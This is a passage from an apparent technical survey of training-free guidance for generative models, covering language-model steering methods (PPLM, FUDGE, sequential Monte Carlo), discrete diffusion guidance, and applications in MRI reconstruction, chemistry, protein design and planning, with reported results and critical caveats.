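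Without a constraint, following the gradient soon produces unnatural text that the attribute model still scores highly, much like fooling images for an image classifier. PPLM therefore penalizes the KL divergence between the changed next-token distribution $\tilde p$ and the unchanged one $p$. It then samples each token from a distribution proportional to $\tilde p^{\,\gamma} p^{1-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0.8 and 0.95.

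Human judges rated 11% of unguided passages as on topic, compared with 47% of passages guided by PPLM's gradient. The share rose to 52% when PPLM also generated several passages and kept the best, but selecting the best passage without the gradient reached only 16%. With the gradient alone, average fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 5.

For sentiment, by contrast, choosing among unguided passages worked about as well as the gradient. The gradient raised the share of passages with the requested sentiment from 19% to 40%, selection raised it to 42%, and the two together raised it to 74%. Unguided GPT-2 produces the right sentiment fairly often, so selection has suitable passages to choose from. The gradient alone lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79, and adding selection recovered part of the loss.

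Only the topic version is zero-shot, because the sentiment version relies on a trained classifier.

### Classifiers that read unfinished text

If the reward is the log-probability of an attribute $a$, such as formality, and $\lambda = 1$, then $h(x_{1:i})$ is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given its first $i$ tokens. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier to predict exactly that. They take finished texts with known labels, cut each one off at every possible point, and give every fragment the label of the whole. During generation they multiply the classifier's output for each candidate token by the language model's probability:

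$$p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\; p(a \mid x_{1:i}).$$

To save time, they score only the 200 most probable tokens.

Predicting how the text will end helps when an early word has to prepare for a later one. In one test, FUDGE had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "fear", with a second line of exactly ten syllables. After seven syllables of the second line, "clear" would have rhymed but come too early. The guided model produced "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

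On 154 such couplets, FUDGE satisfied metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time. A fine-tuned GPT-2 did so 21% of the time, and PPLM and unguided GPT-2 never did. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic checker only 45% of the time, mostly because of old pronunciations and loose rhymes. The constraint made the text less fluent, raising perplexity from 44 to 71 and lowering the average grammar score from 0.52 to 0.44.

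Topic control degraded the text less. In a direct comparison, human judges found 74% of FUDGE's passages on topic and 45% of PPLM's, with slightly better fluency for FUDGE. Generating all 420 passages took FUDGE 15 minutes and PPLM a few hours, because PPLM backpropagates through the language model for every token.

FUDGE needs a classifier trained on unfinished text, so it is not strictly zero-shot. For the couplet and topic tasks, Yang and Klein built the training set from 10 million GPT-2 samples. But the topic predictor takes the target word as an input, so a new word list doesn't require a new predictor.

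### Hard constraints and dead ends

Many objectives for text are rules, such as that the output must be valid code, fit a template or avoid certain words. Each finished text then has a weight of 1 if it follows the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so $h$ is the probability that the prior completes a partial text without breaking the rule.

Masking is the common way to enforce a rule. Before each token, the sampler sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero and rescales the rest. The output is always valid, but its distribution can be badly wrong. Suppose texts in the two-token example must end in B. Either first token still allows that, so masking doesn't change the first choice, which is A 80% of the time. It then forces a B, giving AB 80% of the time and BB 20%. Sampling from the prior and discarding invalid texts would instead give AB 20% of the time and BB 80%, because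 B almost never follows A under the prior.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives a more natural example, in which a model had to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. One masked attempt ended with "12 more meet". The sampler could choose "meet" because it didn't yet break the rule, but the obvious next piece, "-ings", was forbidden.

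To correct this, they run several particles and give each one a weight that records how much masking interfered. Each step multiplies the weight by the total probability the prior gave to the permitted tokens. In the two-token example, that total is 0.05 after A and 0.8 after B. Of ten particles, about eight will be AB, with a combined weight of 0.4, and two will be BB, with a combined weight of 1.6. BB therefore gets 80% of the weight, which is correct. Resampling with the same weights during generation drops texts that are heading for a dead end.

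The method is zero-shot because it requires no training. Particles often share their opening words, so Lew and colleagues store and reuse the network's results for those words. They say the method needs about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that keeps several of the most probable partial texts.

Beam search looks for the single most probable text, which can be strange. For "The Fed says", a wide beam returned just "no". The model assigns that answer a probability of about 1 in 125,000, but every individual long continuation is even less probable, because the total probability of long continuations is split among many variants. Lew and colleagues offered only preliminary demonstrations, without benchmark scores.

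### Grammars and running programs

Benchmark results came in April 2025, when Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, extended the method to rules that are too slow to check for every candidate token. They divide the rules in two. A grammar is quick to check, so it goes into the mask. Slower checks, such as running the code written so far, apply only to the token each particle actually chose, and they enter through the weight:

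$$w \leftarrow w \cdot L(x_{1:i-1}) \cdot \frac{\Phi(x_{1:i})}{\Phi(x_{1:i-1})}.$$

Here $L$ is the total prior probability of the permitted tokens and $\Phi$ is the result of the slow check. Partial text has an advantage over partly denoised images because a sampler can run the finished lines of a half-written program and get a definite answer. For Python, the particles therefore advance one line at a time.

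The table shows results with ten particles. The Python task used Llama 3 70B, and the others used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives a measure of drug-likeness between 0 and 1.

| Task | Unguided | Grammar mask only | Mask, checks and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal formally | 6.3% | 8.6% | 41.9% |
| Python for data science | 21.3% | – | 40.7% |
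| Database queries in SQL | 53.1% | 55.9% | 62.0% |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

The slow checks produced large gains on every task except SQL, where the gain was smaller. Correcting for masking helped less, so the bias from masking seems to have been mild on these tasks. Resampling reduced computation. On three tasks, the full method used a tenth as many particles as the same weighting without resampling and did at least as well.

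Two of the larger gains depend on information that a user may not have. The planning check simulates a plan known to be correct, and the Python check runs the code on the same test cases later used to grade it, although it checks only for crashes. The accuracies are also little evidence of what a stronger model could do without guidance.

The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, on top of the overhead of running ten particles. The sampler also needs the model's next-token probabilities, as FUDGE does, and PPLM needs the internal activations and their gradients. Some providers of closed models offer neither. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts training-free methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding. Prompting beforehand and correcting the text afterwards can work with a model that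 returns only text.

### Learned look-ahead

Checks on partial text help only if a failing text shows signs of failure early. A review's sentiment may depend on its last sentence, and a passage that fills a gap has to lead into the words after it. For such objectives, Zhao and colleagues train a network, called a twist function, to approximate $h$. Training raises its output on the openings of texts that turned out to have high weights, and lowers it on openings where it is currently too high. The sampler then multiplies the next-token probability by the twist function's output, as in the exact rule, and can add particles to correct the remaining error.

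Zhao and colleagues also found a way to measure that error. If one exact sample from the target is available, particle runs can bound $Z$ from above as well as below, and the bounds show how far a sampler is from the target. Exact samples are very easy to get for infilling. If the model writes 25 tokens and the last ten are treated as the given ending, the first 15 are an exact sample of what could precede it.

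With GPT-2 as the prior and one-star reviews as the target, the KL divergence of the target from the twisted sampler was 0.47, compared with 0.77 when the twist was trained as in FUDGE. On infilling, with a smaller model trained on children's stories, the corresponding divergences were 8.9 and 19.9. Importance sampling needs a number of samples exponential in this divergence, so a couple of particles would be enough for the reviews, while infilling would need thousands even with the better twist.

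A twist function needs training for each objective, or for a family of objectives such as all possible endings, so this method isn't strictly zero-shot either.

### Masked diffusion

Discrete diffusion models generate all positions of a sequence together, which suits DNA and proteins as well as text. In the most common kind, the forward process adds noise by masking, which means replacing each token independently with a blank symbol. This differs from the rule-enforcing mask above. Let $\alpha_t$ now be the probability that a token is still visible at level $t$. It falls from 1 for a finished sequence to 0 for a sequence of blanks.

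A network learns to fill the blanks. For every blank position, it outputs a probability for each possible token, given all the visible ones. One sampling step leaves visible tokens alone and fills each blank with probability

$$\frac{\alpha_{t-1} - \alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t},$$

drawing the token from the network's output. If the visible share should rise from 50% to 60%, each blank has a 20% chance of being filled.

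The exact guided step is again the h-transform, which weights each possible next sequence by $e^{V_{t-1}}$. Because a single step can fill many blanks at once, the rescaling has to cover every combination. A DNA sequence of 200 letters has up to $4^{200}$ combinations, or about $10^{120}$.

### Gradient-informed logit correction

*Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this sum with a linear approximation. The method represents each token as a one-hot vector and treats the value function as if it were also defined between such vectors. To first order, the effect of changing several tokens is then the sum of their separate effects, so the weight $e^{V}$ becomes a product with one factor per position, and each position can be reweighted separately.

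The method, GILC, works on the network's *logits*, the numbers that a softmax function turns into probabilities. One guided step goes as follows:

1. Run the prior once to get logits $\eta$ for every blank.
2. Draw several complete sequences from the resulting probabilities, filling each blank independently.
3. Score these sequences and calculate the gradient $g$ of their average reward with respect to $\eta$.
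4. Replace $\eta$ with $\eta + \lambda g$, convert back to probabilities and take the ordinary sampling step.

Adding $\lambda g$ to the logits multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda g}$ before renormalization. Suppose the network gives the letter G a probability of 20% at some position. If the gradient for G is 1 higher than for the other letters, and $\lambda = 2$, the probability rises to 65%.

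The third step must differentiate through a random choice of tokens. GILC gives the scorer real sequences, then calculates the gradient as if each choice were a smooth blend of tokens. Like MPGD for images, it doesn't backpropagate through the prior, so the gradient stops at the logits. Dou and colleagues found that the prior's derivatives were numerically unstable and that guidance that used them accumulated less reward.

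A second version handles scorers without gradients. If $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ are the sampled sequences and $\hat x$ is the table of predicted probabilities, the gradient at each position is estimated by

$$g' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\,\big(x^{(i)} - \hat x\big),$$

where $A_i$ is the score of sequence $i$ minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Tokens that appear in the better sequences become more probable. This is nearly the formula that Steepest Guidance uses for images, and like that method, GILC follows the average reward instead of the log of the average exponential. The two agree closely only when guidance is weak or the possible endings have similar rewards.

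Dou and colleagues tested GILC on 200-letter DNA sequences that control gene activity in a liver cell line. They guided the sampling with one predictor of activity and evaluated the results with another, trained on separate data. The table also gives an approximate log-likelihood under the prior and the number of calls per step to the prior and the scorer.

| Method | Predicted activity | Log-likelihood | Calls to prior | Calls to scorer |
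|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.17 | −261 | – | – |
| Best-of-n | 3.73 | −262 | 20 | 20 |
| SMC | 4.15 | −259 | 20 | 20 |
| SVDD | 4.84 | −269 | 20 | 20 |
| GILC, no reward gradient | 5.21 | −270 | 1 | 20 |
| GILC, reward gradient | 7.04 | −267 | 1 | 5 |
| DRAKES (fine-tuned) | 5.61 | −264 | – | – |

GILC with gradients beat even a model fine-tuned for the task, though with slightly lower likelihood. Its sequences also closely resembled natural ones in their three-letter patterns. However, both predictors have the same architecture and may make the same errors, and nobody measured these sequences in cells. GILC also had the highest overall success rate in a protein design test.

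When Dou and colleagues steered the atom types of small molecules toward six requested properties, the version without reward gradients came closer on all six than the version with true gradients.

None of these experiments involved language. GILC fills blanks independently when it looks ahead, so its trial sequences can include the equivalent of "New Angeles", and the score for such a sequence may be misleading. Dou and colleagues expect this to cause substantial errors in text, where neighbouring words depend heavily on one another.

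### Fluency and variety in diffusion text

Selection among particles has more direct evidence in diffusion language models. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues steered MDLM, the masked diffusion model from the toxicity test, toward fluent text. They generated 900 passages per method from 15 opening phrases. Their own method learns a twist function over three rounds of 16 particles, so it uses the same total number of samples as the 48-particle runs. The grammar score comes from a classifier of sentence acceptability, and the last column gives the number of distinct word pairs relative to text length.

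| Method | Samples | Perplexity | Grammar | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 1 | 104.4 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Best-of-n | 16 | 51.3 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Best-of-n | 48 | 44.1 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| FK steering | 16 | 43.1 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| FK steering | 48 | 36.7 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Learned twist | 3 × 16 | 29.8 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

FK steering with 16 particles did as well as best-of-48, using a third as many samples. In the earlier perplexity test it used half as many, with four particles matching best-of-8. Every improvement in perplexity came with some loss of variety, and the loss was largest with the learned twist.

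The perplexity column overstates the improvement in fluency, because GPT-2 supplied both the reward and the final measurement. The grammar column does not fairly compare the last two methods, because Wang and colleagues included the grammar score in the reward for the learned twist but used only perplexity to steer FK. The runs with 48 samples also need roughly 48 times as much computation from the prior as one unguided passage, not counting the scorer or the training of the twist.

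## Kinds of objective, with results from imaging, chemistry, protein design and planning

Zero-shot guidance can target almost any objective, because a tilted distribution exists for almost any reward, but it may not reach that target. Running half-written programs helped language models because many errors show up early, and many objectives give no such early sign. Papers often describe the method more broadly, as a way to pursue any goal. *Seek and You Shall Fold* (Sellam, Bojan and colleagues, 2025), for example, couples a protein generator with "any black-box objective".

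An objective is usable if it can score a single finished sample, if its scores for rough samples give some information about the finished ones, and if it is fast enough to call many times. Diversity fails the first condition because it can't be scored on a single sample. The number of calls depends on the method. FK steering with four particles and five checks makes 20 calls, DPS with 100 steps makes 100, and Diamond Maps with 64 endings at each of ten steps makes 640. If each call is a ten-minute simulation, scoring alone takes about 3 hours, 17 hours or 4 days of computation. Laboratory measurements are too slow for any of these methods, so a trained predictor has to replace them.

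Objectives also differ in what they give the sampler to work with:

| The objective provides | Example | Gradient guidance | Guidance from scored endings | Selection among particles | Noise optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gradient | Image classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only a value | Docking simulation | No | Yes | Yes | Slowly |
| Pass or fail | Correct handedness of a molecule | No | If some endings pass | If some particles pass | Rarely |
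| A known measurement process | Blur, MRI scan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Guidance from scored endings" covers methods such as Steepest Guidance. A known measurement process usually provides a gradient too. Its advantage over a classifier is that the user knows the formula that turns a sample into data, and often the noise level. When both are known, $\lambda = 1$ is in principle the correct guidance strength.

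### Medical imaging

An MRI scanner records the spatial frequencies of an image, a few at a time. Skipping some of them shortens the scan, but many different images then fit the data. Arefeen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, write the measurement as

$$y = PFSx + n,$$

where $S$ applies the sensitivities of the receiver coils, $F$ is the Fourier transform, $P$ keeps only the recorded frequencies, and $n$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_y^2$. The reward has the same form as for deblurring, so DPS applies directly. The scanner's settings enter only through this formula, which means that one prior can serve different coils and scanning patterns.

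Arefeen and colleagues wanted faster scans for stroke patients, for whom a long scan can delay treatment. They trained a prior on public brain scans from about 4,000 people, then fine-tuned it for each type of scan on data from 20 stroke patients, so the method is zero-shot only with respect to the measurement. In tests on public data, the reconstructions were less accurate without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on 20 people worked about as well as fine-tuning on 344.

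For the clinical test, they took standard scans of 80 patients, discarded half of the recorded data and reconstructed the images with DPS. Two neuroradiologists rated the DPS and standard images on a scale from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. The first rated images from all 80 patients and gave the DPS images a higher average for overall quality, 4.8 against 4.5. The second rated images from 21 patients and gave the DPS images a lower average, 4.0 against 4.4.

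Arefeen and colleagues conclude that the images from half the data are no worse than the standard ones. This is less certain because the second reader found significantly more noise in the guided images, and a test on 21 patients could miss other real differences. Discarding data after a scan is also different from scanning faster, and they tried faster scanning on only one healthy volunteer. They also did not test whether doctors would reach the same diagnoses.

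*PaDIS-MRI* (Sanda, Aali and colleagues, 2025) attempted a harder reconstruction, from a seventh of the usual data. Its prior learned from small patches of brain images, in some tests from as few as 25 slices. For each of 60 cases, three radiologists saw the image from the full data and picked the best of three unlabelled reconstructions. At least two of the three radiologists chose the patch-based method in 55 cases. The other reconstructions came from a diffusion prior trained on whole images and a classical method. Because the radiologists only picked the best of the three, the result doesn't show whether it was good enough for a diagnosis. In both studies the readers belonged to the research team, though they didn't know which method had produced which image.

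Even imperfect reader studies are uncommon. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, a 2026 review of 263 studies of many kinds of method, found that only 21.7% reported any assessment by a human reader. None of the 63 studies that stated how much they accelerated the scan reported how closely a computed accuracy measure agreed with readers' rankings. This is a serious gap, because *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) warns that when a scan collects less data, real tissue features are more likely to disappear or spread into places where they don't belong.

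### Fitting the data without sampling the posterior

When many answers fit the measurements, a user may need to know how much those answers differ. For instance, an engineer who monitors carbon dioxide stored underground has measurements from a few wells and needs more than one plausible map to see where else the gas might be.

In *PosteriorBench*, Yao, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight methods recover the whole range of answers in four physics problems. They computed the reference answers by brute force, which for most problems meant importance sampling with many draws from the prior. This is feasible only because the problems are small.

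The table gives results for four of the methods. In each cell, the first number is the error in the average answer and the second is the error in the spread, both relative to the size of the true quantity. FunDPS and DDIS guide a diffusion prior. ES-MDA is a classical method that repeatedly adjusts a group of candidates. ECI writes the observed values directly into the sample during sampling instead of steering toward them.

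| Problem | FunDPS | DDIS | ES-MDA | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow through rock | 0.08 / 0.44 | 0.06 / 0.41 | 0.45 / 1.75 | 0.51 / 1.50 |
| Locating a hidden source | 0.47 / 0.59 | 0.14 / 0.31 | 1.09 / 5.67 | 3.44 / 8.72 |
| Underground carbon dioxide | 0.14 / 0.30 | 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.25 / 1.09 | 0.68 / 1.53 |
| Light through layered material | 0.16 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.39 |

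Guidance did best on the first three problems and the classical method on the fourth. But even the best of the eight methods had an error in the spread of 20% to 41%, depending on the problem. On the rock and source problems, FunDPS and DDIS mostly gave too little spread, so a user would be overconfident. ECI had the largest error in the average on every problem. Yao and colleagues attribute this to its overwriting, which imposes the observed values without balancing them against the prior. The methods differ in other ways too, so overwriting may not explain the whole gap.

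In theory, the guidance strength should grow in proportion to $1/\sigma_y^2$. When Yao and colleagues varied the noise in the source problem, the best strength did rise with $1/\sigma_y^2$, but the strength that gave the best average did not give the best spread. As in the running Gaussian example, tuning the strength alone can't correct both.

The usual score for these methods compares each sample with one true answer, so it does not detect the problem. Training the prior on a wider range of sources lowered this error from 0.42 to 0.30, but the prior's samples matched the reference distribution less well.

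The other limitation is computing time. FunDPS took 5 to 9 minutes per case, while ES-MDA took at most six seconds. For problems that involve waves, such as mapping rock from seismic recordings, guidance has to simulate the waves repeatedly. *AdjointFlow* (2026) points out that this can require as much computation as the classical iterative methods.

### Chemistry: steering by value alone

A transition state is the arrangement of atoms at the top of the energy barrier between a reaction's starting materials and its products. Chemists normally find it with quantum-mechanical calculations that take a lot of computation. GoFlow, a flow model, generates a likely arrangement from a diagram of the reaction, but it often gets the handedness wrong. Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other and can have different biological effects.

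Mark, Galustian and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac-Flow*, corrected this with FK steering and left GoFlow's weights alone. Their objective looks at each atom that can have a handedness and takes the positions $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_4$ of its four neighbours, in a standard chemical order. The volume of the tetrahedron between them,

$$V = \tfrac{1}{6}\,\big[(\mathbf{x}_2 - \mathbf{x}_1) \times (\mathbf{x}_3 - \mathbf{x}_1)\big] \cdot (\mathbf{x}_4 - \mathbf{x}_1),$$

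changes sign in a mirror image. They choose the sign convention so that correct arrangements are negative, and penalise only positive volumes. The penalty has a gradient, but the method uses just its value, calculated on the clean estimate.

An ordinary flow sampler is deterministic and would keep copied particles identical, so Mark and colleagues add random noise at each step and compensate by changing the velocity from $v$ to

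$$v + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\nabla \log p_t,$$

where $s$ sets the amount of noise and time runs from noise to data. Without steering, the samples then have the same distribution as before. If the flow starts from Gaussian noise, the score follows from the velocity by a formula, so no further training is necessary.

The table shows the results on a standard set of reactions. The last two columns give the share of reactions with at least one error in handedness.

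| | Error in distances between atoms (Å) | Error in positions (Å) | Wrong, at atoms whose handedness doesn't change | Clearly wrong, at any atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference structures | – | – | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| GoFlow | 0.123 | 0.527 | 9.0% | 27.8% |
| GoFlow with steering | 0.120 | 0.369 | 0.7% | 5.8% |

The error rates fell to about those of the reference structures. The reference structures have errors partly because some entries in the dataset are wrong and partly because an atom whose handedness changes during the reaction has no clear handedness halfway through. The error rates use nearly the same formula as the steering, so one would expect them to improve. The drop in position error is better evidence, since the objective doesn't include position error. The distance error barely changed because a molecule and its mirror image have the same internal distances. All of these figures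 compare one calculation with another, and nobody ran the reactions.

Some objectives have a gradient that is impractical to compute. In *SteerX* (Park, Go and colleagues, 2025), the reward measures whether the frames of a generated video could show one consistent three-dimensional scene. The scorer reconstructs the scene from the frames, projects it back into images and compares these with the original frames. Backpropagating through dozens of frames would need too much memory, so Park and colleagues use particles instead of gradients. Even with particles, they resample at only four points during sampling, or two for scenes with moving objects.

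### Pass-or-fail constraints

A pass-or-fail score rates a near miss the same as a distant one. Mark and colleagues measured the effect of this using an artificial prior with $2^d$ modes, one at each corner of a $d$-dimensional cube. The goal was to reach the corner where every coordinate is positive. One version of the objective penalised a sample by a fixed amount if any coordinate was negative. The other added up how far each negative coordinate lay below zero.

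With the fixed penalty, steering began to fail once the modes outnumbered the particles. In ten dimensions there are 1,024 modes, and 32 particles placed at random all miss the right one 97% of the time. They then all get the same score, so selection can't favor any of them. With the graded penalty, a particle with eight correct coordinates scores better than one with five, and its copies can correct the remaining coordinates later. Small groups of particles still found the right mode in high dimensions.

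It is therefore worth rewriting a rule, wherever possible, as a measure of how far a sample is from satisfying it. This graded version allows small violations at finite guidance strength, so a user who needs the rule to hold exactly should still check the finished samples.

Selecting among samples can't enforce an exact equality, such as a temperature that must be 20 degrees at one point, because a continuous prior almost never produces an exact match. One can instead overwrite the value, as ECI does, or treat it as a measurement with very little noise. But a small noise level $\sigma_y$ makes the reward steep. In the Gaussian example, the plug-in push is too strong by a factor of $1 + v/\sigma_y^2$, where $v$ is the variance of the possible endings. With $v = 0.64$ and $\sigma_y = 0.1$, that factor is 65.

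### Protein design

Protein designers may want a particular shape, tighter binding or more stability, and only a laboratory test can confirm most of these. *Generative machine learning for protein design* (Wanasekara, Wagle and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 generative approaches and lists the use of experimental feedback among the field's unsolved problems.

RFdiffusion and Chroma, two structure generators published in 2023, made guidance familiar in protein design. RFdiffusion accepts "guiding potentials", which are formulas that reward features such as contacts between protein chains and need no training. Chroma can combine rules such as symmetry with classifiers, but the classifiers were trained on noisy structures, so guidance with them isn't zero-shot.

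Experimental data can also serve as the objective. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures how an atom's resonance frequency shifts with its surroundings, and these chemical shifts carry a lot of information about a protein's structure. The programs that predict shifts from a structure generally have no usable gradient, so Sellam and colleagues guide a diffusion model with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps and varies the better candidates. They report the first structures generated under guidance from chemical shifts. They also report that their experiments revealed serious weaknesses in the predictors, which means a structure may be wrong even if its predicted shifts match the measured ones.

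*ProteinGuide* (2025) can condition many kinds of pretrained protein sequence generators on a separate scorer or on experimental feedback without retraining them, according to the review *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* (2025). The *ProteinGuide* work included a laboratory experiment on a base editor, a protein that changes single letters of DNA. If the scorer has to learn from new measurements of the protein being designed, the method still requires training for the task, even if the generator stays frozen.

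*AMix-1* (2025) reports variants of AmeR, a DNA-binding protein, with up to 50 times the activity of the natural version. The variants came from conditional sampling with the AMix-1 model, so the experiment is good evidence for the generator but doesn't test guidance by an outside objective.

### Combining objectives

A designer who wants a protein to be both stable and active can add the two rewards. Adding rewards multiplies the tilts:

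$$p^*(x_0) \propto p(x_0)\, e^{\lambda_1 r_1(x_0)}\, e^{\lambda_2 r_2(x_0)}.$$

Adding the guidance terms for two rewards generally gives a different distribution from adding the rewards themselves, even when each term is exact. With both strengths set to 1, the correct value function is $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{r_1}e^{r_2} \mid x_t]$, whereas adding the separate value functions gives $\log\big(\mathbb{E}[e^{r_1} \mid x_t]\;\mathbb{E}[e^{r_2} \mid x_t]\big)$. These are equal only if $e^{r_1}$ and $e^{r_2}$ are uncorrelated across the possible final samples given $x_t$. Conflicting rewards usually fail this condition, because samples that score high on one tend to score low on the other.

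Take the running example, with prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and $r_1(x) = -(x-3)^2$, and add a second reward, $r_2(x) = -(x+1)^2$, that pulls the other way. Their sum is $-2(x-1)^2$ plus a constant, so it peaks at 1, and the exact combined target is $\mathcal{N}(0.8, 0.2)$. The three possible pushes share a numerator:

$$\underbrace{\frac{4\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t x_t)}{1+4\sigma_t^2}}_{\text{exact}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{4\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t x_t)}{1+2\sigma_t^2}}_{\text{two exact terms, added}} \qquad \underbrace{4\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t x_t)}_{\text{two plug-in terms, added}}$$

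Following each of them with small deterministic steps gives these results:

| Guidance | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ alone, exact | 2 | 0.33 |
| $r_2$ alone, exact | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| Both, exact | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both, adding the two exact terms | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Both, adding the two plug-in terms | 1.28 | 0.018 |

Adding the exact terms nearly halves the variance. The plug-in version overshoots the peak at 1 and loses almost all the variety. At pure noise, its push is five times too strong, compared with three times for a single reward, because the combined reward curves more sharply.

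Even the exact compromise does not score well on either reward. Its average $r_1$ is −5.04, compared with −1.33 when $r_1$ is the only objective. The values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine which reward is sacrificed for the other, and choosing them depends on the units of each score.

Particle methods can score each sample by the total reward, and the result is correct in the limit of many particles. But samples that meet several requirements can be rare. If 1% of samples meet each of two independent requirements, only one in 10,000 meets both. Adding approximate guidance terms can still be useful in such cases, as it was when the two classifiers steered a face model toward blond men.

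### Planning with goals set at run time

A diffusion model trained on recorded sequences of states and actions can generate plans. Diffuser (2022) used a prior trained on such sequences without a particular goal, then guided it toward plans with a high expected return. Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, note that the guidance came from a learned value function, which did have to be trained for the task.

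Planning from a given start to a given goal needs no trained scorer, because the objective only fixes the two ends of the plan. But a prior trained on short sequences can't generate a long plan as a single sequence. Recent methods generate overlapping segments and make them match where they overlap, which is another case of combining objectives.

The simplest way to join two segments is to average their predictions in the overlap. Suppose a path can pass an obstacle on the left, at −1, or on the right, at +1. If one segment goes left and the next goes right, the average is close to 0, where the obstacle is. If each of nine segments went left or right at random, the chance that all nine would go the same way is 1 in 256. Real segments influence one another during sampling, so they match more often, but Lee and colleagues found that valid plans still became much rarer as the number of segments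 grew.

The paper's method, RCD, uses the frozen prior to detect these bad averages. It adds some noise to the clean estimate of the plan, denoises it again and measures the error as how far the plan has moved. A plan near a mode comes back almost unchanged, while a plan at 0 tends to come back near −1 or +1 and so has a large error. RCD guides the sampler with the gradient of this error, plus a penalty for segments that disagree.

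The table shows success rates in the largest simulated mazes. All three methods use the same prior. CompDiffuser passes information between neighbouring segments, and CDGS searches through a population of candidate plans.

| | CompDiffuser | CDGS | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point | 69% | 74% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot | 67% | 83% | 89% |
| Humanoid robot | 44% | 35% | 62% |
| Planning time, moving a point | 8.0 s | 44.7 s | 4.9 s |

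RCD was less successful at planning from camera images, reaching the goal in 18% of attempts in the larger of two mazes. In all of these tests, the goals changed at run time but the walls didn't. The prior had learned the walls from its training data, so an obstacle added later would need a separate reward, such as a penalty for every point of the path inside it.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling*, trace the trouble with joining segments to noise. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be three frames of a plan, with $u_2$ shared by two segments. If $u_1$ and $u_3$ are related only through $u_2$, then

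$$p(u_1,u_2,u_3) = \frac{p(u_1,u_2)\;p(u_2,u_3)}{p(u_2)}.$$

This lets one build a long plan from a model of short ones. But a noisy copy of $u_2$ doesn't fully determine the clean frame, so the noisy versions of $u_1$ and $u_3$ remain related, and the formula omits this relation. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is proportional to a covariance between what the two segments imply about the shared frame. Adding guidance terms omits the same kind of covariance.

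The method therefore makes the segments agree on their clean estimates. Each plan is a short video, and a second network works out the robot's movements from each pair of neighbouring frames. The simulated tests used 100 combinations of start and goal, 18 of which were covered by the training demonstrations. The method succeeded on 59% of attempts with the familiar combinations and 54% with the new ones. A conventional policy trained to reach given goals dropped from 56% to 15%.

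They also ran the planner on a real robot arm, with ten attempts at each of four tasks. It succeeded 9 and 7 times on the two familiar tasks, and 10 and 8 times on the two new ones. DiffCollage, which joins the noisy segments directly, succeeded in 2 of its 40 attempts. The planner used guidance at run time, unlike the trained robot in Ding and colleagues' experiments with the same kind of arm, which acted without it. The video model and the movement network both learned from demonstrations in the same scenes, so the new tasks required new combinations of familiar movements.

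## Samples outside the data distribution

Guided images can come out distorted even though the prior alone would produce realistic ones, much as the averaged plans ran into obstacles. Lee and Lee distinguish this from a milder failure, in which a guided image misses the target class but still looks like a photograph. A user can discard a realistic picture of the wrong bird and try again, but this helps little if guidance distorts most samples.

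### The manifold assumption

Almost every combination of pixel values looks like static. The *manifold assumption* is that real data lie on or near a surface, the manifold, whose dimension $k$ is far smaller than the dimension $d$ of the surrounding space. A finished sample is *off-manifold* if it lies far from this surface. Since real data also scatter a little around the surface, "far" needs a cutoff. In a synthetic test, Lee and Lee used the distance from the true surface within which 95% of the real points lie.

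A partial sample still contains noise, so it should lie some distance from the data manifold. *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata et al., 2024) shows that if the manifold is flat, noisy samples concentrate at a distance of about $\sigma_t\sqrt{d-k}$ from a copy of it scaled by $\alpha_t$. If the manifold of 256 by 256 colour images had 1,000 dimensions, that distance would be about $442\sigma_t$, give or take $0.7\sigma_t$. A partial sample is off-manifold if it lies outside this thin shell, whether it has too much noise or too little.

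The prior's network learned to denoise samples from the shell, so its clean estimate may be badly wrong for samples outside it. A bad estimate makes the next partial sample worse, and the errors compound. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* demonstrates this with a mixture of two Gaussians, where a small extra drift at every sampling step carried the samples far from the original distribution.

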